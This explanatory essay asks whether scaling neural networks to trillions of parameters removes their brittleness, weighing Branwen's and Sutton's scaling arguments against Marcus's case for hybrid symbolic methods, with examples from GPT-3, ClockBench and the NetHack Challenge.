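# Can Scaling Neural Networks to Trillions of Parameters Overcome Their Brittleness?

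## What parameters, scaling and brittleness mean

Neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Language models are among the largest, and they can write essays and working code but also make mistakes that nobody with the same skills would make. Researchers call this brittleness. A brittle network handles some inputs correctly but tends to fail when they change in ways a competent person could ignore or manage. Since OpenAI presented GPT-3, a very large language model, in 2020, researchers have disputed whether brittleness fades as networks grow or comes from the way people build and train them.

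Less than a year after GPT-3's release, BigDATAwire's *Experts Disagree on the Utility of Large Language Models* (2021) reported opposing views of the same generation of models. Kjell Carlsson, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, thought they had brought artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the breadth of human ability, one step closer. Andrea Vattani, whose company Spiketrap analyses what consumers write online, granted that each GPT had improved on the last but saw diminishing returns and models "hitting a wall". Part of the trouble in such exchanges is that "scale" and "brittle" each have several meanings.

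### Parameters and next-token training

A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The network turns its input into numbers, multiplies them by parameters, adds up the results and repeats this through many layers to produce an output. The parameters start at random values, so the first outputs are useless. Training then adjusts the values automatically, without a programmer choosing any of them.

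GPT-3 learned by predicting text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. One test item in the GPT-3 paper, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, runs "George bought some baseball equipment, a ball, a glove, and a". Suppose that the next word is "bat". If the network gave "bat" a probability of 0.5, its penalty is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69; if it gave "bat" only 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. The average penalty over all N tokens is the loss:

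$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Here $t_i$ is the actual token at position $i$, and $p$ is the probability the network gave it after seeing the tokens before it. The training algorithm computes whether raising or lowering each parameter would have reduced the loss, adjusts every parameter slightly in that direction, and moves on to the next batch of text. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is always the token that comes next. Engineers call this first, general stage pretraining. The loss has no term for truth or good sense, so these lower it only to the extent that they help predict the next token.

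The number of parameters measures a network's size, but developers also scale up training data and compute. Data is measured in tokens of text, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations. The three quantities are connected because every token has to pass through the network. For GPT-3, the published figures work out at about six operations per parameter per token. But the quantities can also change separately, as they do in some of the models that *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) lists.

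| Model | Developer and year | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 curie | OpenAI, 2020 | 6.7 billion | 300 billion | 1.2 × 10²² |
| LLaMA-7b | Meta, 2023 | 6.7 billion | 1 trillion | 4.0 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 davinci (the full GPT-3) | OpenAI, 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| LLaMA-2-70b | Meta, 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.1 × 10²³ |

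LLaMA-2-70b has two fifths of GPT-3's parameters, yet it took more than two and a half times the compute to train, because Meta used nearly seven times as much text. Which model is larger therefore depends on whether size is measured by parameters, training text or compute. Token counts can also include repeated text. OpenAI gathered about 500 billion tokens for GPT-3 and trained it on 300 billion, but it sampled them unevenly. Training used the text of Wikipedia 3.4 times on average and left out most of the filtered web text.

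Parameter counts nevertheless became the usual way to describe the growth of language models. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 had 175 billion, about 117 times as many. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reported that GPT-3 could perform tasks from a few examples in its input, or none, which GPT-2 mostly could not do. In January 2021, *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) presented one of the first models with more than a trillion parameters, Google's Switch-C, which had 1.6 trillion.

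### Three senses of scaling

Switch-C is an example of growth in parameters alone. It is a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters (the active ones) for each token. Certain layers contain many alternative blocks, or "experts", and a small router sends each token to just one of them. Switch-C has 2,048 experts, so most of its parameters are unused for any given token. It has about 143 times as many parameters as T5-XXL, an earlier Google model with 11 billion, but does about a seventh of the arithmetic on each passage. Fedus and colleagues designed it to test whether raising the parameter count helps when the arithmetic per example stays constant. They trained it to fill in missing tokens rather than predict the next one. GPT-3 is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, so its 175 billion parameters are not directly comparable with Switch-C's 1.6 trillion.

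Pure scaling means increasing parameters, data and training compute while keeping the architecture and training objective the same. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 comes close. Brown and colleagues kept GPT-2's design except for a change in how some layers attend to earlier tokens, and they describe their approach as a fairly straightforward enlargement of the model, the dataset and the length of training. They also trained eight model sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens, so only size and compute grew within that series. The scaling hypothesis, the claim that general intelligence will emerge from simple networks trained at large enough scale, is mainly about pure scaling. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay responding to GPT-3, cited the model's results as a reason to go on to trillions of parameters.

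Scaling can also be combined with new training methods, and most people now encounter it in this form. Zhou and colleagues distinguish "scaling up" from "shaping up", which means later adjustments such as training on examples of instructions or on human ratings of answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, from 2022, was shaped in this way and has the same 175 billion parameters as GPT-3, so any improvement over GPT-3 does not come from a higher parameter count. Reasoning models also belong in this category, because developers train them, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that succeed), to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

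If a new commercial model makes fewer odd mistakes than the last one, but its developer changed the size, the data and the training method together, outsiders can't tell which change was responsible. Comparing a raw model with a shaped-up model of the same size is more informative. Zhou and colleagues had nine such pairs: six from BLOOM, an openly developed family, and three from LLaMA.

### Five kinds of brittleness

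The term "brittleness" is older than language models. Critics of classical AI used it for expert systems, programs of hand-written rules that could not cope with noisy or incomplete knowledge, according to *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (Hergert, Berend and colleagues, 2025). For neural networks, the term covers at least five kinds of failure.

- Failure under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use: models that already struggle to read clocks do worse when the hands have an unusual shape that they have rarely seen, IEEE Spectrum reports.
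- Sensitivity to wording: a model may get "Add 3913 and 92" wrong and "3913 + 92 =" right, an example from Zhou and colleagues.
- Vulnerability to deliberately chosen inputs: the makers of HellaSwag, a test in which one picks the best ending to a story, selected items that fool language models and that people find easy.
- Inconsistency between repeated runs: when researchers ran twelve models three times each on the same medical assessment task, several that looked excellent on one run failed outright on another, according to *Beyond accuracy*.
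- Elementary errors beside expert performance: AI reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test named ClockBench read analog clocks correctly only about half the time, against 90.1% for people, in figures from Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026).

Specific examples of brittleness go out of date. The Decoder reported a top score of 13.3% when ClockBench was new, but models have improved quickly since then, so clock-reading may well stop being a good example. Fixing one weakness does not show whether models still fail in the same way on other tasks.

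A system can also be brittle in one way and not in another. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a test of agents (language models that act through software tools), is based on the observation that an agent can be consistent under ideal conditions and still fail when a user paraphrases the request. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured reliability more broadly. They found that most of their 15 models coped well with deliberately introduced technical faults, such as failed tool calls, but that the models differed widely in how much rewording alone affected them.

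Repeated runs of the same task can differ partly because most systems draw each token at random from the predicted probabilities, and one different draw can make two runs diverge. Rabanser and colleagues turned this randomness off where the models allowed it, and outcomes still varied. Rounding differences in parallel arithmetic are one likely cause, since even a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks.

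### Brittleness and error rate

Two models can make the same number of errors and differ in brittleness. For example, two models could each score 90% on a test of 900 easy questions and 100 hard ones. Model A answers every easy question correctly and misses every hard one. Model B gets the hard questions right but misses 100 of the easy ones, a different and unpredictable 100 each time.

A measure from Rabanser and colleagues distinguishes the two models. It is the average of $(2p-1)^2$ over all tasks, where each task is run several times and $p$ is the share of its runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, and a task that succeeds half the time contributes 0. Model A therefore scores 1. For model B, each easy question has $p = 8/9$ and contributes about 0.60 over many runs. With the hard questions included, model B's average is about 0.64.

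Someone who knows model A can send the hard questions to a person and leave the rest unchecked. With model B, any of the 900 easy answers could be wrong, so somebody has to check them all. However, if runs err independently, asking model B each question three times and taking the majority answer would cut its mistakes from 100 to about 31, while model A would gain nothing. Voting doesn't help once an agent has issued the wrong refund, and it doesn't remove errors that recur whenever a question takes a certain form.

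Recurring errors of that sort appear even when accuracy is very high. Hergert and colleagues asked seven openly available models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, whether a given item belonged to a list of three or four. They varied the phrasing, punctuation and list order over more than 60 million queries. Average accuracy was 98.6%. Yet Llama-3.3-70B could say correctly whether "East" was in a set listed as hearts, clubs, spades and get it wrong when the list ran hearts, spades, clubs. The share of questions whose answer changed with the order was much higher than the error rate, so the failures were spread over many questions rather than concentrated in a few difficult ones. The models had to reply in a single word, so they could not write out intermediate steps, and they were not the strongest available at the time. The result shows that a model can be both highly accurate and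 brittle, but not how common this is among better models.

Ordinary scores can also hide large differences in reliability between models. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared accuracy on single prompts with a stricter score that requires success on all ten closely related versions of a prompt. On instructions about the number of words to write, OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 96.0% to 88.0%, while Qwen3-32B, a much weaker model, fell from 83.1% to 40.0%, so the gap between them grew from 13 points to 48.

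### Three questions in one

Whether trillions of parameters can overcome brittleness is therefore three questions: whether greater size reduces errors, whether it removes brittleness, and whether it is enough for general intelligence.

Scaling may reduce errors without reducing brittleness. A larger network could cut its error rate from 10% to 1% while its remaining mistakes stayed just as scattered over easy items. Users might even find those mistakes harder to catch. Zhou and colleagues point out that early models failed at sums like "20 + 183" so regularly that nobody used them for addition. Mistakes on four-digit sums did harm only after later models could add numbers of 50 digits or more, which gave people reason to trust them as calculators.

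A system can be free of brittleness without being intelligent. A pocket calculator, for example, adds reliably. It is less clear how brittle a system could be and still count as a general intelligence. People are sometimes brittle too, since the subject matter of a simple logic puzzle can sway their answers even when it is irrelevant to the logic.

General intelligence also has no agreed definition, and the experts in BigDATAwire were in effect judging it by different standards. Carlsson was struck by skills that carried over from one domain to another, such as a model learning to count without being trained to. Michelle Zhou, founder of the chatbot company Juji, looked for social and emotional intelligence and an understanding of what speakers leave unsaid. Vattani compared GPT-3 with a child and judged it "probably less intelligent than a three-year-old". Carlsson and Michelle Zhou could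 both be right about what a model can do and still disagree about whether it is generally intelligent.

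## The view that scale is enough

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on statistics and AI, had expected that making language models larger than about 100 billion parameters would be hard to justify. GPT-3 passed that size, and its loss kept falling at the rate that smaller models had suggested. *The Scaling Hypothesis* takes this as support for the old and unpopular idea in its title. If that idea is right, neural networks fail in odd ways because they are too small. Branwen writes that as network, data and compute grow together, training becomes more stable, and networks generalize better and pick up new tasks from a few examples, although nobody designed them to. He calls these effects the "blessings of scale".

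Some people at OpenAI already believed this. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, said in summer 2019, "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things." He thought the field had long had the right ideas but lacked data, compute and the conviction that combining them would work, a position he has since qualified. Branwen names Dario Amodei, then a research leader at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, as another believer. Both men have said that scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate loss to parameters, data or compute, led them to build ever larger systems, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). Before the 2020s, most AI researchers were looking for better architectures instead.

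### Strong and weak versions

Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis holds that once researchers have found an architecture they can apply to almost any kind of data, they need only train larger networks. More sophisticated behaviour will then emerge, on this view, because it is the easiest way to do well on so many different tasks. He compares such networks to the human brain, which looks much like a scaled-up primate brain.

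He attributes a weak version to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In this version size matters too, but researchers must first invent the right algorithms, roughly one for each module of the mammalian brain, and compute is mainly a tool for finding them. Once the modules work together at the level of a rat, reaching human level would require little more than scaling them up. This description comes from a rival in 2020, not from DeepMind itself. When a model makes an absurd mistake, the strong version recommends training a larger model, while the weak version suggests that a module may be missing.

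Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, use "weak" and "strong" differently. Their weak version holds that error rates fall as a power law of compute, and their strong version that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as errors fall. They argue that evidence could refute only the weak version, since the strong one doesn't predict which abilities will appear or when. Branwen's hypothesis can't be refuted either, because a failure at any given size can always be attributed to the model being too small. He concedes that he knew of nobody who had predicted GPT-3's abilities quantitatively or who could say what its successors would learn.

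### "The Bitter Lesson"

Branwen relies on *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computation beat methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, most researchers had tried to encode what people understand about the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, with search and learning from self-play. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and cylinders.

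Sutton argues that computation keeps getting cheaper, but over a period somewhat longer than a typical research project, so built-in knowledge looks good during the project and later holds the system back. He adds that the contents of minds, such as our ideas of space, objects and other agents, are too complex to write down, so programmers should build in only the methods for discovering them. If he is right, patching a brittle network with hand-written common sense would help for a while and then become an obstacle.

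The four cases are good evidence against betting on hand-crafted knowledge, but much weaker evidence for any particular alternative. Sutton names search and learning as the methods that scale, but the essay doesn't mention next-word prediction, and the vision networks he praises still have some structure that their designers chose.

### The pretraining argument

Branwen gives a separate reason to think that predicting text could lead to general intelligence. It has four premises.

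1. Text records the effects of logic, causes and intentions. People write that ice cream melts in the sun and that a character lied because she was afraid.
2. Better prediction eventually requires a model of those things. Once a network has mastered spelling and common phrases, its remaining errors fall where the next word depends on what is going on.
3. Training rewards better prediction, whatever skill produces it.
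4. Larger networks can keep improving, provided that data and compute grow with them.

So a large enough network, trained on enough text, would have to learn logic, causation and people's motives to keep lowering its loss. Sceptics often say that only real generalization and reasoning can cope with the long tail of rare situations. Branwen replies that if they are right, a model that copes with these situations must have learned to generalize and reason.

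The third premise is true by construction, and few people would dispute the first. Whether the argument succeeds depends on the second and fourth, and above all on the word "eventually".

### From 8 bits to 0.7

Branwen describes training as a fall in bits per character to show how late understanding would arrive. Bits measure the same kind of penalty as the loss formula, with logarithms to base 2, so the penalty for a fifty-fifty guess is 1 bit. A network that has learned nothing gives equal probability to all 256 possible values of a one-byte character, so its penalty is log₂ 256, or 8 bits, per character. Branwen's figures are illustrative and based on watching small networks that predict one character at a time.

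| Bits per character | What the network has learned | What still goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing | Everything |
| About 5 | How often each letter and the space occur | The output is gibberish |
| 3 to 4 | Words, spelling, punctuation, plurals | Words are real but sentences mean nothing |
| Below 3 | Which words occur near each other, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" | Predictions ignore how the words relate |
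| About 2 | Enough word order for some sentences to make sense | "Washington was President after Jefferson" |
| 1 to 2 | Pronouns, genres, a few human-sounding sentences in a row | A living character is dead ten sentences later |
| About 0.7 | Human-level prediction | |

His example of a late step is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". Any reader would notice "he" in place of "she". Suppose that one network understands pronouns perfectly and another picks "he" or "she" at random. The second pays 1 extra bit at a single point in a sentence of 73 characters:

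$$\frac{-\log_2 0.5}{73} = \frac{1}{73} \approx 0.014 \text{ bits per character}$$

That agrees with Branwen's figure of under 0.02. Learning the letter frequencies lowered the loss by 3 bits per character, about 220 times as much. Contradictions over longer stretches of text affect the average loss even less. If a network confuses "alive" and "dead" once in every 10,000 characters (roughly 1,700 words), and each mistake adds 1 bit, its average loss rises by 0.0001 bits per character.

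A small fall in loss late in training can therefore reflect a large gain in good sense. Branwen compares this with human lives, in which nearly everyone handles everyday actions well but one bad decision among millions can put a person in jail. But because good sense affects the loss so little, it is also a weak signal to learn from. In a 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he wrote that a GPT model memorizes an incredible number of facts before reasoning becomes worth learning, because facts lower the loss much more often. On this account, the mistakes that people find most absurd should be among the last to disappear, and GPT-3's lapses are to be expected in a network whose loss still has further to fall.

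### Why shortcuts should give way to rules

Branwen writes that "neural nets are lazy". Training favours whatever lowers the loss soonest, which at first is usually memorized text or some superficial feature. These shortcuts make a network brittle because they work only on inputs that resemble the training examples. He claims that enough varied data makes general rules easier to learn than shortcuts.

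Addition illustrates this. There are 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and Branwen estimates that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general procedure, so memorizing two-digit sums takes less space. But there are a million pairs of numbers up to 999, and ten billion pairs of numbers with up to five digits, so the table of sums eventually takes more space than the procedure. At some point, perhaps abruptly, the simplest way for the network to predict the text is to do arithmetic, which also works for sums that never appeared in training. Branwen expects the same of other skills, including learning a new task from a few examples, though he suspects GPT-2 was too small or had too little training to acquire that one.

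One obvious objection is that a larger network also has more room to memorize its training data. Branwen answers that a big network acts like a crowd of smaller ones. The errors of those that have only memorized differ and cancel out, which leaves a preference for simple solutions. He admits that researchers still debate why large networks generalize at all. His account therefore gives no reason to expect much from extra parameters alone, since the data must also be rich enough to make memorizing fail. This fits a result he cites in which the variety of the data changed but the size of the network did not. Agents trained on hundreds of levels of a video game learned those levels and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to manage levels they had never seen.

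It is also unclear whether a model that has learned a rule will apply it in every case. In Zhou and colleagues' example, the model whose answers to addition problems depended on the wording apparently had some way of adding that it didn't always use.

### World models from pattern-matching

The second premise of the pretraining argument implies that a system that only looks for patterns can develop a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they change. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of language models, saw no sign of one in GPT-3. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied in 2022 that human world models may themselves be made of patterns.

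Alexander begins with how unreliable human reasoning is. Shortly before his wedding, he dreamt that the bride failed to appear and he married a friend rather than disappoint the guests, which made complete sense to him in the dream. He also cites the Soviet psychologist A. R. Luria, who told Uzbek peasants that bears are white wherever there is always snow and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow, then asked what colour the bears there are. One man answered that he had seen only black bears and didn't talk about what he had not seen. (He may have been able to draw the conclusion but unwilling to vouch for a stranger's claim.) Alexander infers that people aren't born with a separate faculty of logic. In his view, the brain predicts patterns, then patterns among those patterns, and with age, schooling and concentration some of the deepest layers come to work like formal reasoning.

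Two further arguments concern the brain's structure. The first is that much of what a brain region does seems to come from training. Two facts suggest this: when one part of a brain dies, another can usually take over its work, and literate people have a fairly consistent brain area for reading, although writing is too recent for evolution to have produced one. The second is that humans and chimpanzees separated roughly five million years ago, which gave evolution enough time to enlarge the brain but probably not to produce a fundamentally new design.

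These arguments make the idea plausible but don't show that it holds for language models. Evolution had shaped the brain for hundreds of millions of years before it grew larger in our ancestors, so that growth was not like enlarging a network that starts with random weights. Alexander grants that much is built into brains, and he put his confidence at "close to 50-50". He disagreed with Marcus about whether anyone could already rule the possibility out.

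### The gap between perfect and actual prediction

Branwen had doubts about the pretraining argument long before GPT-3. He calls it "logically impeccable" but says it never convinced him, because it felt like a magic trick. Some algorithms could solve any problem in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe to run. Similarly, a perfect predictor of text would have to understand what it reads, but training might never produce one.

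He lists several ways it might not. The traces of reasoning in text could be so faint that a network would need more text than exists. The network might have to be impractically large, or the architecture could stop improving while it still performs poorly. Or the network might keep absorbing facts and surface detail without ever learning anything deeper. GPT-3's performance changed his mind. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objects in *larger language models may disappoint you* that this rests almost entirely on comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3, when enthusiasts need some idea of when a model would get close enough.

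The human benchmark also has a weakness, because 0.7 bits is an average over many strings. Branwen asks how anyone could deny understanding to a model that predicted every string as well as a person does, but a model could match the average without doing that. A network that remembers far more names, dates and quotations than any human reader would use fewer bits on them, so it could reach 0.7 bits overall and still guess Janelle's pronoun at random. Guessing adds only 0.014 bits per character, even in the sentence where the pronoun appears. Such a network would be brittle, and it is a realistic outcome if networks learn facts long before they learn to reason, as Branwen believes.

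### Where the holders stand in 2025 and 2026

*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay that warns against taking the idea too simply, says the whole industry now rests on the principle that a bigger model with more compute gets better. In a 2020 essay, Branwen asked whether GPT-3 would start a race to build systems 100 times its size that would train on video, images and robotics as well as text, and would also plan and act. He added a note to that essay in October 2025 saying "Roughly, yes." But the systems he imagined combined size with supervised and reinforcement learning, so their arrival is not a test of scaling alone.

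He has also objected to how people talk about a slowdown. Under a power law, each further reduction in loss takes a larger increase in scale than the last, so returns diminish from the start. In *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* he argues that the phrase should mean results worse than the known laws predict. That is a fair standard for loss, but it can't settle an argument about brittleness, which loss barely reflects.

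His record on brittleness itself is more limited. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* he predicted that the largest vision models would eventually withstand images altered to fool them. In a 2025 annotation he calls this "not yet proven" and says researchers abandoned the question, partly because the field turned to small models. He had also predicted little progress in self-driving cars, because a car can't run the largest models and has to be extremely reliable.

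Sutton has moved furthest from the people who quote him. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models mimic people who have world models but have none themselves, so they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He also argued that they have no goal, because predicting a token changes nothing in the world, and that without a goal there is no right or wrong thing to say. Patel answered that models notice mistakes and change approach while solving a problem, and that a system which wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad surely has the goal of solving problems. Sutton accepted that mathematics can supply a goal, but called it a special case, closer to computation, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned by acting.

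Reinforcement learning has narrowed this disagreement for tasks whose answers a computer can check, but it does not address Sutton's other complaint, that a language model's weights (its parameters) never change while people use it. He makes this complaint in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed, his former student, hold what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is so much more complex than any mind that every model of it is a rough approximation and has to keep adjusting to its current surroundings. If they are right, a network that stops learning will stay brittle under distribution shift at any size. Branwen expected scale to solve this problem too, once developers let large networks keep training while in use. In a 2025 note, he writes that research strongly supports the idea but that nobody yet applies it in practice.

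Sutton now regards language models as both a positive and a negative example of his lesson. They use enormous computation, but they do so by learning from human knowledge, and the internet holds a finite amount of it. He calls synthetic data, which is training material generated by software, "a big mistake" as a way around this limit. Javed objects that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good. He gives the example of a drone that must navigate by echo like a bat. It could learn from its own flights, whereas useful synthetic data would require experts who already understood the problem.

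Even so, Sutton is not pessimistic about AI. He told IBM in 2025 that more computing power is useful but is not the core of intelligence, and he gave human-level AI a one in four chance within five years and an even chance within fifteen. Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that he left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, in July 2026 to found a laboratory for AI that learns in real time. He and Javed are also aiming for a trillion parameters, in a system that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts.

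## The view that brittleness comes from the method

Gary Marcus, who disagreed with Alexander about world models, also thinks that language models need more than size, but for a different reason than Sutton. He holds that a neural network can fill in the gaps between its training examples, which he calls interpolation, but has no dependable way to go beyond them, which he calls extrapolation. Cases unlike the examples keep coming up, so networks keep making absurd mistakes, and on this view a larger network trained the same way will make them too.

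In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) listed ten weaknesses of deep neural networks, from their need for large amounts of data to how easily people can fool them. He traced many of these weaknesses to this problem.

### Copying odd numbers

Marcus's clearest evidence is a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to copy a number, f(x) = x. He wrote each number in binary, with one input and one output per digit, and used only even numbers for training. The networks learned the training examples and could copy some even numbers they hadn't been trained on, but they failed on every odd number.

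| Number | In binary | In the training set? | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1100 | Yes | 12 |
| 6 | 0110 | No | 6 |
| 14 | 1110 | No | 14 |
| 15 | 1111 | No | 14 |

The network failed because it was trained only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, so it learned to end every answer in 0. The input for the last digit was also always 0. Training changes a connection in proportion to the signal coming through it, so the connections from that input never changed, and the network never learned to pass on a 1.

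Marcus tried adding more units and more layers, and neither helped. Training on more even numbers would not have helped either. This is the strongest form of the case against scale, because a network cannot learn from an input that is always zero, however many parameters it has.

The training examples were all even binary numbers, so they fit both "copy the number" and "copy every digit except the last and put 0 there". Odd numbers would have ruled out the second rule, and a model trained on much of the internet has seen plenty of them. People assume the first rule, but the network had no reason to. The experiment therefore shows that these networks lacked the preference for simple, general rules that people bring to the task. Branwen thinks that large networks acquire this preference from varied data, and an experiment with a few units and a few training numbers can't test this.

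### A rule and a table of cases

Marcus's remedy is symbol manipulation, which he explains in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) with the equation x = y + 2. Suppose a system has learned only individual cases, in which 4 gives 6 and 8 gives 10. Given 6, it can take the midpoint between the two known answers and correctly return 8. Given 1,000,000, it has no nearby cases to use. A symbolic program stores the rule instead, using variables (x and y), an operation (addition) and a way of binding a variable to a value. If it binds y to 1,000,000, it returns 1,000,002, even if nobody has tried that number before.

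Almost all ordinary software applies general rules. A word processor's copy command, for example, works on any stretch of any document. In Leah Hoffmann's interview with him, *‘Not on the Best Path’*, Marcus compares this to knowing what "even number" means, and says that neural networks only ever have the equivalent of a list of even numbers.

He wants hybrids of neural networks and symbolic programs rather than a return to symbols alone, which did badly at recognizing images and speech. One of his examples is spell-checking. Google can learn from its users' own corrections that "teh" means "the", without any spelling rules. But it also turns "cleopxjqco" into "Cleopatra", which it probably didn't learn that way, since hardly anyone can have typed that before. Hybrids could also draw on the large share of human knowledge that already exists in symbolic form. Engineers can sometimes prove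 that a symbolic program is correct, which they can't do for a large network.

The main reply is that networks can learn rules without anyone building them in. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. The training data contained less than a third of the possible pairs. The network first memorized those pairs, and much later it began to get the others right. The researchers analyzed the network and found that it had learned to convert the numbers to sines and cosines and combine them with trigonometric identities, a method that works for any pair. Kenneth Li and colleagues had already trained a similar network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. The training data didn't include the board, but the researchers could read the positions of the pieces from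 the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity, its predictions changed to match the altered board.

These results rule out the idea that networks only ever store lists, but they don't fully answer Marcus's objection. All 113 numbers appeared somewhere in training, and every Othello game used the same 64 squares, so both networks were handling new combinations of familiar parts. The odd numbers in Marcus's experiment contained a part that was never used in training. For language models, the disagreement is then about how often real problems contain parts that are unfamiliar in this way. With trillions of tokens of training text, this probably happens much less often than Marcus assumed in 2018.

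At least one of Marcus's ten points no longer holds. He defined a "schmister" as a sister over 10 but under 21, and noted that a person can use the word at once. He wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition. Two years later, Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 definitions of invented words, and it used the words in plausible sentences.

### Outliers, loss and scaling laws

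The argument also holds that training on more data won't close the gap. Marcus uses the term "outliers" for cases that differ greatly from the training examples. In one of his examples, a Tesla in self-driving mode met a person standing in the road with a stop sign and recognized neither, so the driver had to take over. Small changes can also cause failures. The 2018 paper describes a system that played the video game Breakout well until researchers moved the paddle to a different height, and sixteen question-answering models whose average accuracy fell from 75% to 36% when researchers added one irrelevant sentence to the passage.

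Both sides agree that more data turns some outliers into ordinary cases, but they disagree about the rest. Marcus thinks that in an open-ended world, too many outliers will always remain for uses where a single error can kill someone, though he accepts the same technology for low-stakes tasks such as sorting his holiday photos. His examples can't show how fast the number of remaining outliers shrinks, because each comes from one system at one time. Showing this would require measurements across models of different sizes.

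Marcus also objects that scale improves the wrong quantity. Scaling laws describe how well a model predicts words, and in his Nautilus essay he denies that this amounts to comprehension. Branwen partly agrees, since Janelle's pronoun barely affects the loss. But he concludes that understanding arrives late, while Marcus sees no evidence in a falling loss that it will arrive at all. Marcus is right on this narrow point, because showing that comprehension improves requires tests of comprehension.

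Finally, Marcus points out that scaling laws are observations and could stop holding. He compares them to Moore's law, the decades-long trend in computer chips, which has arguably slowed. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made the same comparison in December 2024. The point is correct, but we can't infer from it when scaling laws would stop holding. In March 2022 Marcus suspected that the limits were already near, because DeepMind and Google had found that larger models improved little on measures such as truthfulness and common sense. GPT-4 came out a year later, and in February 2025, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, Marcus counted it as "one more huge advance" and said he had never claimed to know how many there would be. He also conceded that his 2022 essay had not foreseen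 how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, might work.

In the same post he said he had been right about most other points, including his prediction that the field would need new techniques. By then, OpenAI and others had turned to reasoning models because further pretraining was producing smaller gains than they had hoped. This is evidence against pure scaling, but it gives little support to symbols in particular, since almost any new technique would have fulfilled the prediction.

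### The NetHack Challenge

Marcus's best experimental evidence for symbols comes from a 2021 competition, run by researchers at Facebook and elsewhere, for programs that play the video game NetHack. In this 1987 game, displayed entirely in text characters, the player must retrieve an amulet from a dungeon of about 50 levels. The game builds a new dungeon every time, and death is permanent. A hand-written program won the competition. Marcus reported the score as 3 to 1 and suspected that the new dungeons were the reason, since a player can't memorize the map and has to reason about what monsters, food and tools do.

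The organizers' report, *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022), confirms the result. The best symbolic program had nearly three times the median score of the best neural entry, and its best game scored five times as high. The winner, AutoAscend, switched between strategies that its programmers had written. It stopped exploring to fight when a monster appeared, and stopped fighting to heal in an emergency. Its rules for eating were to eat fresh, safe corpses until full, then rations, and to pray only when fainting from hunger and at least 500 turns after the last prayer. Such rules apply to any corpse on any level, which is what Marcus means by operations over variables.

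But the best "neural" entry was a hybrid that used a neural network for fighting and hand-written rules for exploring, eating and handling equipment. So a program made only of rules beat the kind of system that Marcus recommends. The symbolic programs also started with expert knowledge of NetHack and the networks with almost none, so the contest did not test only the difference between symbols and networks. The symbolic teams wrote what they knew about the game into their programs, often in thousands of lines, while a network that learns by trial and error had to discover it from occasional rewards. Hambro and colleagues say it is unclear how to give a network that kind of advice.

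In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) reduced this handicap by training networks on recordings of AutoAscend's games. This and changes to the network's design more than doubled the median score of earlier neural players that learned from recordings. Scaling up alone did not close the gap with the best symbolic programs. This supports Marcus's view, though the networks were trained only on NetHack.

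Nobody came close to winning. AutoAscend's median score was 5,300 points, which the organizers rated just above beginner level. Winning human games average 6.98 million points.

### How language models play NetHack now

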